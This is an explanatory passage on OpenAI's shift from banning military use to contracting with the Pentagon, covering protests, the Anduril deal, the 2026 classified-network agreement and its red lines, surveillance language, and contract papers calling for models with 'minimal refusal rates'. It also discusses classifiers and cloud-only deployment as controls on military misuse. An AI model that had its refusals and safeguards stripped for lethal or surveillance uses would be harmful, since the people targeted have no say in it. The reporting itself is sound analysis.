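A commenter speaking for the forum LessWrong argued that terms of service are promises by users to a company, so it was "kind of deceptive" to accuse OpenAI of going back on a commitment. LessWrong, for example, asks its users not to send too many automated requests but considers itself free to make exceptions. Elmore granted that she might have done some of this because she had mixed up the two documents.

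The example doesn't carry over well to a ban on military use. A limit on automated requests protects the website's owner, who may waive it. The military clause, if it protected anyone, protected people whom military action might harm, and they had no say in waiving it. Although the clause was not a binding promise, the public could fairly take it as a statement about whom OpenAI was willing to serve.

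If Samin is right, the announcement was wrong to suggest that OpenAI had broken a rule it had set for itself. But it would also mean that the ban never bound OpenAI and gave the public less assurance than it appeared to. That is awkward for the company, and it is close to Elmore's complaint when she asked what the policies were for.

The LessWrong commenter also had a more practical objection. The commenter had attended an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one because they saw little reason to think that military work made an AI catastrophe more likely, and they did not want to be counted as supporting a separate cause. Samin said the three participants he spoke to would gladly have come to a general protest about OpenAI's race to build AGI. The small demand brought in some people but put off others who shared PauseAI's main aim.

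### Other protests in early 2024

No other protest at OpenAI's offices in early 2024 appears to have taken up the military clause. An early version of PauseAI's list of past protests has only one entry for 2024, the 12 February protest. The event page had also advertised a gathering in Britain, location undecided, but the list does not include one. Both organisers told VentureBeat that they would probably protest again. Local News Matters (2026) reported that a crowd picketed OpenAI's headquarters in March 2026 over a new contract, with the Pentagon again the main grievance.

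## OpenAI's military work after the change

In January 2024 OpenAI described only modest military work and said that no one, including the armed forces, could use its tools to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. Two years later it signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes".

The Pentagon was planning a research agreement with OpenAI at the end of that month. It would have been the first addition to OpenAI's military work, but it is unclear whether the two sides ever signed it. When OpenAI gave examples of its Pentagon work in February 2026, it mentioned the DARPA collaboration and a later pilot programme but not this agreement. Joint research would have been consistent with the January assurances as long as it did not involve weapons.

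### Shooting down drones

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a company that makes drones and other weapons for the US armed forces. OpenAI's models were to help Anduril's counter-drone systems process incoming data quickly so that operators could detect and respond to aerial threats. OpenAI said the work was defensive and consistent with its policies because it did not involve building systems designed to harm others.

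Eleven months earlier, though, Niko Felix had listed destroying property among the banned uses, and a system that shoots down a drone destroys property. An interceptor is also a weapon in any ordinary sense. The rule contained no exception for defence, so OpenAI either read one into it or gave Anduril different terms. OpenAI could say that it wrote the rule with aggression in mind, and few people would object to stopping a drone about to hit a barracks.

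Some employees objected within hours, in internal messages seen by The Washington Post. One asked how OpenAI could be sure that nobody would use the technology against aircraft with people in them. Another thought the company was playing down the implications of working with a weapons maker. Executives answered that the work was limited to defensive systems, and other employees supported the deal.

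### The 2025 prototype agreement

In June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, of which it committed about $2 million at signing. The Pentagon wanted prototypes for both "warfighting" and "enterprise" problems (roughly, office work). OpenAI emphasised the office work, announcing the pilot as part of OpenAI for Government, a programme meant to help public employees "cut down on the red tape and paperwork". It also said that all uses had to follow its usage policies.

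The contract documents place more emphasis on military uses. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, from the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept dates all four agreements to July 2025, although the Pentagon announced OpenAI's in June. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon hoped to refine their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

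The companies also became advisers to the Pentagon. They could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and in return they would comment on its AI strategy, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of their own future models. Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, saw a conflict of interest in letting companies report on the dangers of what they sell. Her objection is strongest if the Pentagon has no other source of advice. Developers know their unreleased models better than anyone outside, so the Pentagon has reason to consult them, though it also has reason to check their answers.

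These papers show what OpenAI agreed to attempt, but not which prototypes it delivered. Even so, an agreement covering warfighting and autonomous systems goes well beyond the two projects Makanju described at Davos.

### ChatGPT for military staff and a drone-swarm trial

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would bring a custom version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal for AI tools. The portal was two months old and already had more than a million users, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. OpenAI expected staff to use ChatGPT for unclassified work such as summarising policy documents and drafting contracts. It described the safeguards as "supporting all lawful uses".

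Most of these tasks are paperwork that OpenAI's defenders could have cited in 2024. But OpenAI also listed "procurement and contracting materials," and its public policies already banned weapons procurement. A Pentagon clerk who drafted a missile contract would be doing a task OpenAI had advertised and breaking its public rule, which is why the Pentagon needed its own terms.

The launch took longer than planned. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the service went live on 31 August after months of security tests. Officials from both sides said anonymously that they did not want people to use the portal's models for combat. OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT is unsuited to combat because it needs too much computing power and too good a connection. Those are sensible reasons to expect office work on GenAI.mil, though an official's preference is weaker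 than a ban. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the system has clearance for sensitive unclassified data.

The drone-swarm trial that Shoker discussed also became public in February 2026. Participants planned to use OpenAI's open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Shoker found the rules for such work vague. They are also hard to enforce, because OpenAI can close a ChatGPT account but cannot monitor or switch off a model running on someone else's computer.

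### The classified-network agreement

Anthropic, a rival that makes the chatbot Claude, had been negotiating with the Pentagon over the use of its models on classified networks. It wanted the contract to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any purpose it considered lawful. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a "supply-chain risk" and gave it six months to hand its work to another provider. Hours later, Altman announced OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon. In late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless", Vincent reports.

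Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI said it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It opposed the action against Anthropic and asked the government to offer the same terms to everyone. It also announced three "red lines". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the contract language that was supposed to protect them.

| OpenAI's red line | Contract wording published on 28 February 2026 |
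|---|---|
| no directing of autonomous weapons | no independent direction where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
| no mass domestic surveillance | no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" |
| no high-stakes automated decisions | no decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities" |

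In each row, the contract wording is narrower than the red line because it depends on what existing law or policy requires. Apart from these limits, the Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes". The published wording has no general ban on developing weapons, injuring people or destroying property, which is the clearest departure from the assurances of January 2024. For example, nothing in it rules out an officer lawfully asking a model to help plan an airstrike.

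OpenAI says the principles it later published for national security work, which do not rule out targeting, "reflect an evolution in our approach". It attributes this evolution to changes in AI, in safeguards and in the threats that countries face.

### Technical controls instead of usage policies

OpenAI argued that its agreement was safer than its rivals', including Anthropic's original contract, because it did not rely mainly on usage policies. The Pentagon would reach the models only through the cloud, so OpenAI could check requests itself, including with classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests. OpenAI would not supply models without safety training or install them on "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as drones). OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government, and safety researchers would also be involved. If the Pentagon broke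 the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

OpenAI had a point about the limits of usage policies, as the removal of its own ban on military use shows. Unlike a written policy, a technical check can stop a request before anyone acts on the answer.

A classifier can only enforce the rules it is given, so if the contract allows the Pentagon to plan strikes, even a working classifier will not block that use unless OpenAI chooses to be stricter than the contract. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, so it could do this in theory, but Altman reportedly told staff in early March that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* questions how a few OpenAI specialists could oversee an organisation with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff.

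Restricting the models to the cloud is a better safeguard against autonomous weapons than against anything else on the list. A model in a data centre cannot control a drone that has lost its connection, and armies routinely jam connections. This is not a guarantee, since the model could still control a drone with a good link. The restriction also does not cover the open models in the swarm trial, which need no connection to OpenAI.

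### Do the limits go beyond existing law?

Critics read the contract as a promise to obey the law, presented as something more. The published text supports them on autonomous weapons, because the limit applies only where law or policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes much of that policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen it. The excerpt supports this for the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, but its general reference to "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date.

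Surveillance was the more heated subject, because much of what people feared was legal. Fortune (2026) described experts' worry that AI can combine scattered details about a person, such as location, finances and search history, into a picture of that person's life. Government agencies can buy such data. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, wrongly claimed on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to acquire or analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept pointed out that a declassified intelligence report from 2022 described the practice, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant and with its lawyers' approval.

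On 2 March OpenAI announced additional language prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" with purchased personal data. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the changes after a widespread backlash but had not yet formally signed them.

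If the Pentagon may lawfully buy and search Americans' data, a contract that forbids deliberate surveillance with such data is stricter than the law, so the critics' reading is no longer quite right on this point. How much stricter depends on words the excerpt doesn't define. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling files on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not a neutral observer, but readers can check his objection against the text. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card", because agencies that collect data on foreigners often gather information on Americans incidentally.

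The exclusion of intelligence agencies presumably also does not cover U.S. Cyber Command, which is a combat command and not an intelligence agency. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson found a $3.5 million contract with the command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. The contract was active when OpenAI issued its March statement, but its size does not show what the work was. Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's board, used to lead both Cyber Command and the NSA.

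Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said only publishing the whole contract could clear this up. OpenAI did not publish it, and Mulligan told one questioner that she was not "obligated to share contract language with you".

### The resignation and the protests of March 2026

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, resigned over the agreement in early March. She accepted that AI had a role in national security, but said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than OpenAI had given them. She was criticising the haste as much as the contract, and Altman conceded much of this criticism when he described the deal as "definitely rushed". People inside the company had argued over the Anduril deal, but this time a senior employee left and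 publicly explained why.

Protesters returned to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters that month, and on 6 March others set up models of killer robots in front of the Capitol in Washington. It is unclear from accounts of the San Francisco picket whether it was much larger than the February 2024 gathering, which drew dozens. The protests differed more clearly in their aims, since protesters in 2024 had added the Pentagon late to a protest against AGI, while in 2026 their main grievance was the contract itself, parts of which they could quote.

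OpenAI also made some concessions in 2026, which it had not done two years earlier. The pressure came from a wider argument among customers, lawyers and OpenAI's own staff, just after a competitor had refused similar terms. The protest in Washington cannot have caused the concessions, because OpenAI had announced the surveillance language four days before it.

### The "minimal refusal rates" papers

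In September 2026 The Intercept reported on a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that expanded the 2025 agreement. It required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models made for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A refusal is when ChatGPT declines a request, such as one to rank targets for an airstrike. Khlaaf took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". It could also mean fewer needless refusals, such as declining to summarise a report because it mentions a bomb. The documents do not specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

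OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed" to such language. He said that the document was an early draft, that OpenAI rejected the clause, and that the Pentagon removed it before signing.

The Pentagon changed its account of the document several times. The Intercept had asked for only final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard this. A Pentagon aide then suggested there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full explanation and stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

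A separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The accepted text could have been either the one with the clause or a corrected one, so this fits both accounts. A Pentagon spokesperson later said that the phrase is in no "active" contract, which is narrower than Evans's denial and would be true even if a replaced version had contained the phrase. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its account is based on the government's own documents and its lawyer's words. The papers show that the Pentagon wanted such models, but not whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply them. The correct document does not appear to have become public by early December 2026.

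The amendment of 27 February, which covers the classified networks, raises the same question. The government blacked out all of the text under the same heading about Mission Models. It also blacked out a section called "System Oversight", which has no counterpart in the documents released for Google and xAI. That section may contain the controls that OpenAI describes, but outsiders cannot check. A clause left unredacted allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. OpenAI had cited such engineers as a safeguard in February, but The Intercept shows that their job is also to help the military use the system.

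### The usage policies now in force

OpenAI's public rule on weapons has meanwhile become stricter. The policies in force since 20 November 2026 prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). The version that took effect on 29 October 2025 used the same wording. The rule now covers procurement and makes clear that it applies to ordinary guns and shells.

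Under one of the November changes, services that let their own users reach OpenAI's models directly now need OpenAI's approval, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* explains. In 2023 the Pentagon had access to the models through Microsoft, whose separate agreement with OpenAI may well exempt it from the new requirement.

An engineer at an arms manufacturer who uses an ordinary ChatGPT account to design a missile therefore breaks OpenAI's rules more clearly than they would have in January 2024. The Pentagon has its own contract, and its published parts do not repeat the ban.
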